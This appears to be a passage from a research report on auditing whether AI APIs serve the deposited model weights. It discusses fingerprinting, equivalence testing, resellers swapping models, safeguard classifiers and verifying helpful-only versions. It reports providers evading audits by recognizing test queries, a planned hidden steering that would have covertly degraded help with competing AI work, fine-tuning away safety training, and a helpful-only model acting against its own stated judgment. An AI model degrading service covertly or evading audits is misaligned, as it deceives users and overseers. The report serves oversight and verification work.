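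The three weaker settings most resemble an out-of-date deposit, because the substitute in each was Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier release of the same size. In the one that used long replies from the developer's own platform, power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and 25% substitution. No experiment substituted more than 25%. If a developer moved its whole service to a slightly different model, the temperature fit might absorb part of the change, and a test of the whole distribution would probably suit the host better.

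### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

All these tests are sensitive to how a model words its replies, which a system prompt easily changes. The facts a model remembers are more stable. In *KBF* (May 2026, later extended), Fang, Feng and colleagues use obscure numerical facts as a fingerprint. They look for questions that are hard enough for models to disagree on but that the reference model answers the same way each time. A consistent wrong answer is as useful as a right one, because the test only checks whether the answers match.

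The auditor first asks the reference model to propose such facts and stores those the model repeats under different prompts and settings. The auditor then questions the model again to measure how often its answers differ from the stored ones, and calculates an upper bound *p*₀ on that rate. Finally, the auditor puts the same questions to the suspect API. If *k* of *n* valid answers differ from the stored ones, the p-value is the probability of at least *k* differences in *n* independent tries, each with probability *p*₀ of a difference.

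For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team kept 224 questions, and the model gave inconsistent answers to about 1.3% of them. The upper bound on that rate is roughly 4.4%, so a service would fail if about 16 or more of its answers differed.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models and detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a dishonest reseller, with no false alarms when they compared each of the 16 models with itself. They then varied system prompts, temperatures and added reference documents, and their method still made no errors. Model Equality Testing, which had raised one false alarm in the 16 earlier comparisons, raised false alarms in 29 of 30 honest cases under these varied conditions.

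When only some requests went to another model, that share had to reach 15% to 55%, depending on the substitute, for the method to detect the substitution 95% of the time. An audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the preparation of the questions. In a field test of companies that resell access to models, 7 of 28 endpoints failed, and six of those seven were advertised as Claude models.

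This method needs only API access to the reference and suspect models, so it already works on closed models. A host could generate the questions from its copy and keep them private. But a developer that retrains a model to refuse more requests has no reason to change the model's knowledge of obscure facts, so the updated model might pass easily. Passing would be good evidence that the API runs a model closely related to the deposited copy, but much weaker evidence that it runs the same version.

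### The audit of resold access

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied several of these methods to closed models. They studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and compared 24 endpoints from three of the services with the developers' official APIs.

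Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, failed a fingerprinting test that sends a fixed list of questions and matches the replies against a database of known models. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Model Equality Testing also found differences in most comparisons, though its result for the same endpoint sometimes changed with the set of prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable these verdicts are by setting up three honest endpoints and three dishonest ones. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed dishonest ones 18.67% of the time. The false-alarm rate is far lower than in the tests with altered system prompts, probably because the honest endpoints here used the same settings as the reference.

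All three services passed the fingerprinting test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through these services, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but limited how much it could reason before answering. If so, findings about the model's medical ability did not carry over between Google's API and the resellers, even though the weights matched.

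The audit concerns resellers, who profit from serving something cheaper, so it provides little evidence of how often developers misdescribe their own models. The researchers also had no weights for the closed models and had to treat the official API as correct. A host instead uses its copy of the weights as the reference and tests the official API against it.

### Providers that recognize the tester

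Cai and colleagues point out that a provider can easily defeat methods that rely on well-known benchmark questions if it recognizes the test queries. Auditors can respond by making tests look like ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues drew their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sent each prompt only once. Fang and colleagues' method can generate new questions for each audit and rephrase them in many ways.

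Neither group claims this is enough against every opponent. Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and Fang and colleagues state that theirs offers no cryptographic protection if the provider recognizes the questions perfectly.

The host should use ordinary accounts and spread its queries over time, as when testing whether a log is complete. It could also ask customers to donate past conversations. The rank test needs only one reply per prompt, so it would suit this data if the host knows the full prompt and settings behind each reply.

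### Applying the tests to closed models

Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose published weights gave the researchers a reference they could run. A deposited copy gives the host such a reference for a closed model. The host can generate as many reference replies as it likes, score API replies over the full vocabulary, and try quantized or retrained versions to see what each test would catch. On long replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the power of *API-TAIL* fell from 69% to 8% when Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most probable tokens at each position instead of the full vocabulary.

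The host has the weights but not the rest of the serving system, and each missing part can produce a false mismatch. Mei and colleagues' test flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although there was no sign that it served another model. The host therefore needs the developer's system prompt, or an API that adds none. Filters cause a similar problem by replacing some replies with a standard refusal. The host would do better to run the same filter on its copy's replies than to discard the affected prompts, because discarding them would leave the subjects where the filter acts untested.

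Hidden reasoning is a harder problem. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the API may show only a summary of it or nothing. The probability of the visible answer depends on reasoning the host cannot see, so *API-TAIL*'s scores are no longer correct. Mei and colleagues turned reasoning off for their short-reply tests. Model Equality Testing avoids the problem because it needs only samples, and the copy can produce final answers after its own reasoning. The rank test should also stay valid if the host scores answers from both sides in the same way, though it may lose power.

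Some APIs also ignore the temperature a customer asks for or don't let the customer set it. Model Equality Testing easily detects a difference in temperature, so the host has to know the production value or allow for a range. If some requests go to a different model by design, the host also needs to know which ones.

Log probabilities would help with several of these problems. Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence from software alone because they are sensitive even to quantization. They do vary slightly between machines. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned up to 20 log probabilities per token and Anthropic's returned none. As a small first step, a developer could give the host's testers access to log probabilities without building a system for replaying records.

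The developer should state its settings before the test. Otherwise, it could explain away any mismatch by citing an undisclosed system prompt. The host can then run its copy in each approved configuration and treat only replies that fit none of them as a mismatch.

### How much difference to accept

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, explain why a test of equality is the wrong way to establish a match. The test has little power in small samples, so a host with a small budget would accept almost any deposit. Two real systems are almost never exactly alike, so a large enough sample will show a difference, and a host with a big budget would end up rejecting sound deposits over rounding.

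An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The parties first agree on a margin θ, the largest difference they would consider harmless. The test then assumes that the difference is at least θ and declares a match only if the data are strong enough to rule that out:

H₀: *D*(*P*, *Q*) ≥ θ, against H₁: *D*(*P*, *Q*) < θ.

Here *D* is any measure of distance, such as the MMD. The method comes from drug trials, where a company has to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one.

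Suppose the host and the developer agree that refusal rates may differ by up to 2 percentage points. The copy refuses 10.0% of a set of requests and the API 10.5%. What each test concludes, at the 5% level, depends on the number of replies:

| Replies from each side | Test of equality | Test of equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No difference found | Not enough evidence of a match |
| 10,000 | No difference found | Match within 2 points |
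| 100,000 | Difference found | Match within 2 points |

More data makes the equality test more likely to reject a deposit that both sides would call sound, and the equivalence test more likely to accept it.

Liu and Gandy built equivalence tests for whole distributions using the MMD. One version uses a normal approximation and has high power, but it can produce too many false matches when the margin or the sample is small. The other estimates chance variation by repeatedly resampling the data. It controls the error rate but needs more data to reach a conclusion. For a host that publicly states that two models match, the second seems the safer choice.

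*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for a regulator that has certified a model and later has only API access to it. The test scores each reply for one behavior, such as toxicity, and checks whether the scores differ from those of the certified version by more than a tolerance ε. It keeps a running total that starts at 1 and grows as evidence of a difference larger than ε accumulates. At a 5% false-positive rate, it raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. The regulator can check the total after every batch of replies without raising the overall false-positive rate.

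In experiments with no tolerance, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models by fine-tuning. For Llama-3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time within 2,000 replies. False alarms stayed below 5%. But this test assumes that the difference is within the tolerance until the data show otherwise, so failing to detect a difference after a few hundred replies doesn't prove a match. The test suits a regulator looking for a violation, but a host that wants to certify a match needs the equivalence test.

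The margin is the hardest part to settle. Liu and Gandy suggest computing the smallest margin at which the test would reach a chosen power. A host learns from this what its sample can support, but not which differences matter to researchers. It is more meaningful to measure differences that everyone accepts. Richter and colleagues included the original model with altered sampling settings among the variants they compared, which shows how large a harmless change can look. A host could do the same with different number formats and serving programs, then measure the distance to an earlier release and set the margin between the two. If the harmless changes are as large as the distance to the earlier release, the host needs a different measure of distance.

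A single margin for all text would also be a poor guide to individual findings. When Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of services with the difference in their scores on a programming test, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the score differences. It makes more sense to set margins for the behaviors researchers study, such as refusal rates for work on refusals, and to agree on them before anyone sees the results. Research on activations is harder to cover this way, because two networks can produce very similar text through different computations.

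## Depositing versions without safeguards

Some researchers want to study a version of a model that the public can't use, to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, which changes its weights, and also put filters around it, which leave the weights unchanged. A deposit "without safeguards" could therefore contain the deployed weights without the filters, or different weights that lack the refusal training.

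### Four things a developer might deposit

The base model is the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably answer questions. Further training turns it into an assistant. If the developer leaves out the training to refuse, or trains the refusals away afterwards, the assistant is a helpful-only model, which tries to help with everything. The public uses the safety-trained model, and a developer can deposit its weights without the production system's filters. A developer can also deposit the full production system, including its filters, system prompt and routing.

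| Deposit | Questions it can answer | Where it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | What the model learned in pretraining, and which internal patterns were there before it became an assistant | How the assistant behaves, and how capable it is, since later training adds skills |
| Helpful-only model | How much help a person could get if every safeguard failed | How often the product refuses, and how it reasons about harmful requests |
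| Safety-trained weights without filters | How refusals work inside the network, and how easily prompts or fine-tuning defeat them | What users can get, since filters stop some requests |
| Full production system | What users actually get | Which part of the system caused a result, unless researchers can switch parts off |

Developers choose among these versions for their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in June 2026 reports tests of three of the four. The main alignment assessment, which looks for deception and other harmful conduct, tests the safety-trained model without the new filters. Some of the weapons tests use a helpful-only version, because refusals would otherwise lower the scores. A smaller set of tests runs with the production filters on.

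### One set of weights behind several products

A weight check can reveal little about a model's safeguards. In the June release, Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, have the same weights. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the app tells the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists, without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the cybersecurity ones. All three versions would have the same weight hash.

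At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Anthropic considers Fable 5's performance effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Switches were much more common on some subjects. Anthropic found that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. In about 440 automated investigations that tried to elicit misuse, over half of the conversations switched. A researcher studying misuse on a perfect copy of Fable 5's weights would therefore be studying a model that many people attempting misuse never reach.

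The arrangement continued in November 2026, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* described the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. A host could therefore use one deposit to study both if it attached the right filters for each.

The first version of Fable 5 had a safeguard that would have been harder to notice. Anthropic planned to make the model less useful for building competing AI systems in a narrow set of cases, and not to tell the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the original system card, which lists changing the prompt and steering the model's activations among the methods. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, and it now openly sends such requests to an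 Opus model.

Neither method changes the weight file, so a host would have found nothing wrong even if it had checked the hash and had attestation that production machines had loaded the right file. Replaying production records could have exposed the difference, because a steered model chooses different tokens, but only if the sample included requests about building AI models. Attestation of the serving code would also have helped if someone had read the code.

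Assuming that Anthropic published a weight hash and its production machines attested to it, a host could have learned the following:

| Case | What a matching hash would confirm | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Both products use one set of weights | Which filters surround each |
| Fable 5 | The main model is the deposited one | Which requests went to Opus 4.8 |
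| Fable 5 as first released | The main model is the deposited one | The hidden steering and prompt changes |
| Fable 5 after a change to its filters | The weights are the same as before | That the product now answers different requests |

Anthropic changed the filters more than once. In July 2026, Fable 5 returned from a suspension with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked, "in over 99% of cases", the technique that had prompted US export controls. In August, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A biologist could have noticed a large change in the product even if the weights had stayed the same.

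A weight check would still have been useful in July, when many users thought that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less capable. Paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recounts that an outside benchmarking company established within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. An attested hash would have shown at once that the weights were the same. To explain the lower scores, users would also have needed to know how often the classifier redirected tasks.

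A host that wants to study Fable 5 as a system therefore also needs Opus 4.8, the classifiers, the rules that connect them and the system prompts, with a hash and date for each. The host also has to choose which interface to copy, since the same flagged request can get a reply from Opus 4.8 in the app and a refusal in the API.

### Who already tests versions without safeguards

Governments already test models without safeguards. In the US, developers "frequently provide" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified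 settings. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

In its announcement, NIST doesn't specify whether the versions without safeguards are retrained models or ordinary ones with the filters off. This matters because a model with its filters off can have the same hash as the product, but a retrained one can't. NIST also gives no procedure for checking that a version CAISI tests is related to the one the public gets, and it doesn't mention handing over weights.

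The UK AI Security Institute appears to have tested the June 2026 Claude model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic lists cyber capability tests by the institute, which would make little sense with the filters on because Opus 4.8 would handle much of the testing. The institute also attacked Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic reports that in a brief testing window it made progress toward a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request. More generally, Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

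### Why a helpful-only model is hard to match

A host can check safety-trained weights against the public service with any of the methods described so far, but a helpful-only model has no public counterpart. Because it was trained differently, its hash won't match the production model's. Its replies to replayed conversations will differ too, most of all on the harmful requests researchers want it for. The host can only show that the helpful-only model is closely related to the production model and has similar abilities.

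Developers don't always check that a version without safeguards performs like the final model. For Mythos 5, experts assessed biological and chemical weapons risks mostly on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. Anthropic says it did not directly compare this version's performance with the final model's, but expected the capabilities relevant to risk "to have been broadly similar". That expectation is reasonable for two versions from the same training effort, but a host that publishes findings about the helpful-only version would be asking the public to accept it without a measurement.

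### Shared ancestors and training records

The most direct evidence of a relationship is a common ancestor, a checkpoint from which the developer trained both versions. The developer publishes the ancestor's hash and keeps records of the training that led from it to each version. The later the two versions split, the more training they share. If they split right after pretraining, long separate training could have given the production model skills that the helpful-only version lacks. If the developer instead makes the helpful-only version by training refusals out of the finished production model, the production checkpoint is the ancestor, and only one short stretch of training needs to be verified.

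Publishing the ancestor's hash doesn't prove that either version came from it. To test that, someone has to repeat part of the training and check whether the result matches the developer's claim. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that makes this practical for fine-tuning. It was designed for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a closed model and want evidence that the company did so as agreed.

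AFTUNE treats training as a grid, with the model's layers along one side and the training steps along the other. In each step, the program processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights. A block covers a few neighboring layers over a few consecutive steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. These numbers include the weights at the start and end of the block and the optimizer state, a running record that helps determine the next adjustment.

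After training, the customer picks some blocks. An enclave loads the saved numbers for each one, checks them against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Neighboring blocks share the numbers at their boundary, so any undeclared edit by the company has to fall inside a block, where repeating that block's calculation would reveal it.

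As with production records, the customer must choose the blocks at random after the company has sent the hashes. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking 10 gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one, and checking 30 raises it to about 96%.

Jin and colleagues found that training took 11 to 28% longer for Qwen3-14B and 18 to 36% longer for Llama-3.1-8B, depending on block size. Checking one block of these models in an enclave took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. Storage is a heavier burden, since the saved data took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for only 2,048 training examples.

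The chance of detection depends on how many blocks a cheat has to change, as these results for Llama-3.1-8B show:

| What the company did | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a quarter of the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 87.3% |
| Replaced a tenth of the training examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaced a tenth of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
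| Altered a tenth of the weights | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

The last case is the most worrying for a deposit. A developer that wanted its helpful-only model to look harmless might make one narrow edit, such as weakening the model's knowledge of chemistry. The edit could fit inside one block, and checking half the blocks would then miss it half the time. A host that suspected this would have to check every block.

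AFTUNE would also need changes to suit a deposit. In Jin and colleagues' design, the customer supplies the training data and so knows what is in it. In a deposit, the developer chooses the data, and could train the model on examples that weaken its chemistry skills while still producing a perfect training record. To find such examples, the host would have to read the data or have a trusted program search it. However, a host that is allowed to hold the weights could repeat the calculations on its own machines and wouldn't need the developer's enclave.

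The experiments also used models far smaller than the leading closed ones and trained them on fixed sets of examples. Developers now do much of their later training by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program or another model scores them. A record of that training would have to include the answers, the scores and the random choices. Asking for full records of a short run that removes refusals seems more realistic than asking for full records of everything since pretraining.

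### Comparing two sets of deposited weights

A host that holds both the production weights and the helpful-only weights can compare them directly, without training records. For each large matrix in the network, it computes the relative difference

*d* = ‖*W*ₕ − *W*ₚ‖ / ‖*W*ₚ‖,

where *W*ₕ is the helpful-only matrix, *W*ₚ is the production matrix and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

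If two developers train networks of the same shape from different random starting points, the entries of corresponding matrices are almost uncorrelated. The squared difference is then close to the sum of the two squared sizes, so for matrices of equal size *d* is about √2, or 1.41. If a short fine-tuning run changes a typical weight by 1%, *d* is about 0.01. These values are so far apart that the host needs no statistical test to tell when two models are closely related.

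A host can also check whether the differences between the two sets of weights fit the fine-tuning method the developer says it used to remove refusals. One common method adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. If one thin matrix has 16 columns and the other has 16 rows, the change has a rank of at most 16, meaning that 16 independent patterns are enough to describe it. The host can subtract one set of weights from the other and check the rank of the difference for each matrix. Apart from small traces left by rounding, any further patterns would mean that the developer had changed something else.

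Two related models can look unrelated if the developer has reordered the neurons within a layer, which changes the matrices but not what the network computes. The host should therefore ask for both versions in the same layout before interpreting a large *d*. A small *d* shows a common origin but doesn't guarantee equal abilities, since a narrow edit can remove one skill while changing very few weights.

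A host can link a helpful-only model to what users get if it has evidence that its copy of the production weights matches the live service, and then finds that the helpful-only copy differs from the production copy by a small, explained amount. A host that holds only the helpful-only copy can't make this comparison, so developers that deposit a helpful-only model should deposit the production weights too.

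### Equal scores on harmless tasks

The host can't tell from the weights whether the training that removed refusals also damaged the model's abilities, but it can give both versions the same kinds of harmless tasks and compare their scores. The tasks should be close to the dangerous subject without prompting refusals. For research on biological weapons, tasks in ordinary molecular biology would be more informative than tests of general knowledge.

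The host should run this test on the two deposited copies. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered most biology requests sent to Fable 5, so a host that compared a helpful-only copy with the public service would have compared two different models. When Anthropic narrowed the biology filters in August, it kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin. The problem therefore shrank but remained for the most dangerous subjects.

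Such tests need more questions than one might expect. If both models answer a share *p* of questions correctly, and each gets its own *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 80% accuracy and 1,000 questions per model, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.32/1,000), or about 3.5 percentage points. The true accuracies of two models that both score 80% could therefore differ by up to about 3.5 points. The host needs about 3,100 questions per model to reduce the margin to 2 points, and about 12,300 to reduce it to 1 point.

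Even 3,100 questions are too few to certify that the models are within 2 points of each other, because two equally capable models would pass an equivalence test with that margin only about a quarter of the time. For them to pass 90% of the time, the host needs about 8,700 questions per model.

Giving both models the same questions is much more efficient, because hard questions then lower both scores together. The margin of error depends on the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. If that share is 8%, the margin is about 1.8 points with 1,000 shared questions, and fewer than 800 are enough for a margin of 2 points.

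Similar scores are weak evidence that two models are related. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5, 84.3% for Fable 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but scored closer to Opus 4.8, which has different weights. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each made 445 attempts, and with samples of that size a gap of 4 or 5 points could be due to chance. But the filters probably explain part of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to paddo, Anthropic said the safeguards lowered the Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points for the next versions of the two models, released in September.

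A developer could also remove only the dangerous knowledge from a model, which could then still pass a test on harmless tasks. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Comparing the weights shows that the two models are related, the test scores show that the training did no broad damage, and the training data show what the developer was trying to change. A host with all three could reasonably treat the helpful-only model as a guide to the production model's abilities, but not to its behavior.

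### Whether to deposit them

The case for depositing a helpful-only model is strongest for research on dangerous capabilities. When a safety-trained model refuses a question about weapons, the researcher can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Policymakers need to know what the model could provide if its filters failed or developers loosened them, as Anthropic did in August 2026. With both versions, researchers can also measure the effect of refusal training and find where it changed the network.

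The main objection is that the weights could be stolen. Anthropic, which has strong security measures, judged that a sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A deposit gives attackers another copy to target, possibly at an institution with less experience guarding weights.

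It is less clear how much the choice of version adds to this danger. Classifiers are separate from the weights, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would get the model without them. The refusal training would remain, but a thief with some skill could probably remove it, as Richter and colleagues did with three small open models. Stealing a helpful-only model would save the thief that step, which matters most if the weights reach people who can run a model but not train one. Most of the danger comes from depositing any capable weights, so a host that isn't secure enough for a helpful-only model is probably not secure enough for the production weights either.

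The other objection is that a helpful-only model may differ from the released one in more than its refusals. Anthropic ran about 1,450 automated investigations on the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 and found few significant shifts in the harmful actions it took on its own initiative. The largest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and in how well its actions fit its stated views. It would recognize that an AI should not help with a request, and then help anyway. A study of honesty or consistency that used this version would give a misleading picture of the released model.

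Helpful-only training can also be incomplete. Anthropic reviewed a sample that included 1,700 transcripts of the helpful-only version's biology tests. In six cases the model considered refusing before it did the task, and in two it decided not to try too hard to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Anthropic doubts that this affected its conclusions, but a poor score from a helpful-only model doesn't prove that the production model lacks the ability.

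For most research on internals, the safety-trained weights without filters seem the better deposit, because users reach these weights and the host can check them against the live service. For work that needs a helpful-only model, the host could make one itself. The developer would deposit the production weights with the data and program that remove the refusals, and the host would run the training and delete the resulting model when the study ended. The host would then know exactly where the model came from, and the more dangerous copy would exist only as long as someone needed it. The host would need enough computing power to train the model, and would still have to test whether the training had damaged the model's abilities.

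## How often production models change and how fast a deposited copy goes out of date

A deposited copy stays fixed while the product changes. Developers usually announce new models, new dated versions and retirements. They often don't announce small patches, lower-precision number formats or edited system prompts, and they may not know about faults. A host can look up the announced changes but has to detect the others.

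### Pinned names and moving names

A customer chooses a model by putting its name in each API request. A pinned name, such as Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, which includes the version's date, is supposed to refer to one version for as long as the developer offers it. A moving name refers to the newest version, so the model can change overnight without any change to the customer's code.

OpenAI's chat-latest points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI updated it on May 5, May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. The median gap between updates was 35 days, but a deposited copy of the May 5 version would have matched the deployed model for only 23 days. Google also changes the model behind gemini-pro-latest. *Gemini 3 Pro Preview Is Being Deprecated* (Jessie, 2026) gave March 6 as the date the name would switch from Gemini 3 Pro to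 Gemini 3.1 Pro, and March 9 as the date the older model would shut down. An outsider who noticed the switch on the first day would have had three days to compare the two models.

The model served under a pinned name can still change. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and told customers that the weights were the same. Customers could not check this, and even with the same weights, faster code may round numbers differently. In September, the company repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, three days after their release, and advised customers to rerun their tests. It had made a similar repair to GPT-5.4 in March, eight days after that model's release. It is unclear from the changelog whether these repairs altered weights or only code. A host that received its copy on release day could have been holding the faulty version.

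On November 3, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* recorded that text from Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, all released months earlier, carries a watermark. Text watermarks usually work by slightly biasing the choice of tokens, so a replay or an equality test could show a difference even if the weights matched. A host would need the watermarking code and its secret key to rule out the watermark as the cause.

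### Release and retirement dates

This table gives release dates for the main Claude and GPT models from late 2025 to early November 2026, and for two moving names.

| Line | Versions and release dates | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 (Nov 24, 2025), 4.6 (Feb 5), 4.7 (Apr 16), 4.8 (May 28), 5 (Jul 24), 5.5 (Sep 22) | 73, 70, 42, 57, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5 (Sep 29, 2025), 4.6 (Feb 17), 5 (Jun 30), 5.5 (Sep 28) | 141, 133, 90 |
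| Claude Haiku | 4.5 (Oct 15, 2025), 5.5 (Oct 7) | 357 |
| Claude Fable | 5 (Jun 9), 5.1 (Sep 1), 5.2 (Nov 9) | 84, 69 |
| GPT main line, later called Sol | 5.2 (Dec 11, 2025), 5.4 (Mar 5), 5.5 (Apr 24), 5.6 (Jul 9), 6 (Sep 22), 6.1 (Sep 29) | 84, 50, 76, 75, 7 |
| GPT Terra | 5.6 (Jul 9), 6.1 (Oct 26) | 109 |
| GPT Luna | 5.6 (Jul 9), 6 (Sep 22) | 75 |
| OpenAI's chat-latest | May 5, May 28, Jun 24, Aug 6, Oct 7 | 23, 27, 43, 62 |
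| Google's gemini-pro-latest | Moved from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro on Mar 6 | – |

Most of the dates come from the developers' release notes. The date for Fable 5.1 comes from *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs* (KNTS, 2026). A few Claude dates are inferred from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest date each model might be retired. For models with known launch dates, that date is exactly a year after launch.

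The median time before a newer version replaced a model was 73 days for Anthropic (11 models) and 75 days for OpenAI (7 models, leaving out chat-latest). Only 4 of those 18 models were still the newest in their line after 90 days.

A replaced model usually stays available for much longer. The next table shows days in service, starting from the date in each model's name, which can be a little earlier than its release.

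| Model | Version date | Shutdown date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jan 5, 2026 | 676 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 19, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Oct 22, 2024 | Feb 19, 2026 | 485 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Mar 7, 2024 | Apr 20, 2026 | 774 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 14, 2025 | Jun 15, 2026 | 397 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Aug 5, 2026 | 365 |
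| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Nov 30, 2026 | 427 |
| Google's Antigravity agent preview | May 2026 | Oct 5, 2026 | About 150 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 491 |
| OpenAI o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Dec 11, 2026 | 604 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | Jan 14, 2027 | 640 |
| GPT-4o (first of two versions) | Aug 6, 2024 | Jan 14, 2027 | 891 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | Apr 1, 2027 | 504 |

The median for the eight Claude models is 412 days (between 13 and 14 months). The median is 549 days (about 18 months) for 13 general text models, including some not in the table, that OpenAI planned in November to shut down by April 2027. A copy of a pinned version can therefore match a live service for over a year, though it represents the developer's newest model for only about ten weeks. The companies don't publish how many users stay on older versions, so outsiders can't tell how much traffic such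 a copy still represents.

Outsiders can no longer test the deposited copy against the service once the model is shut down, so the notice period is the host's last chance to do so. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. Google also gives at least two weeks' notice before retiring preview models, according to a reply in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on its developer forum.

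Companies that resell access to models set their own retirement dates. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists Claude Opus 5 for removal on November 30, 2026, 129 days after its launch, while Anthropic planned to keep it available until at least July 2027.

### Log probability tracking

To find unannounced changes, an outsider has to test a service repeatedly, which can be expensive. DailyBench, a project that asked five models benchmark questions four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which requests one token at a time and uses the log probabilities that some APIs return with it.

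The method compares a service with its own past, so it needs no copy of the weights. If other evidence shows that the service matched the deposited copy on March 1, and tracking finds no change through June 1, it probably still matched the copy on June 1.

The tracker works as follows:

1. It sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
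2. It repeats the request, because rounding makes the values vary slightly from one request to the next.
3. It averages each token's log probability over the requests. If a token is missing from one list, the tracker gives it the lowest value in that list.
4. It does the same at a later time and compares the two sets of averages.

The measure of change is

*S* = (1/*m*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *m* is the number of different tokens seen, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token *i*. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.60 and another's from −1.20 to −1.00, *S* is (0.10 + 0.20)/2, or 0.15. Shuffling the requests between the two sets shows how large *S* can get by chance.

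A one-letter prompt is enough because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout a model, which slightly shifts its predictions for almost any input. Longer prompts improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

For the laboratory test, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some on real conversations, added random noise to others, and set a share of the weights to zero in the rest. The costs below are for hourly tests at the price of GPT-4.1:

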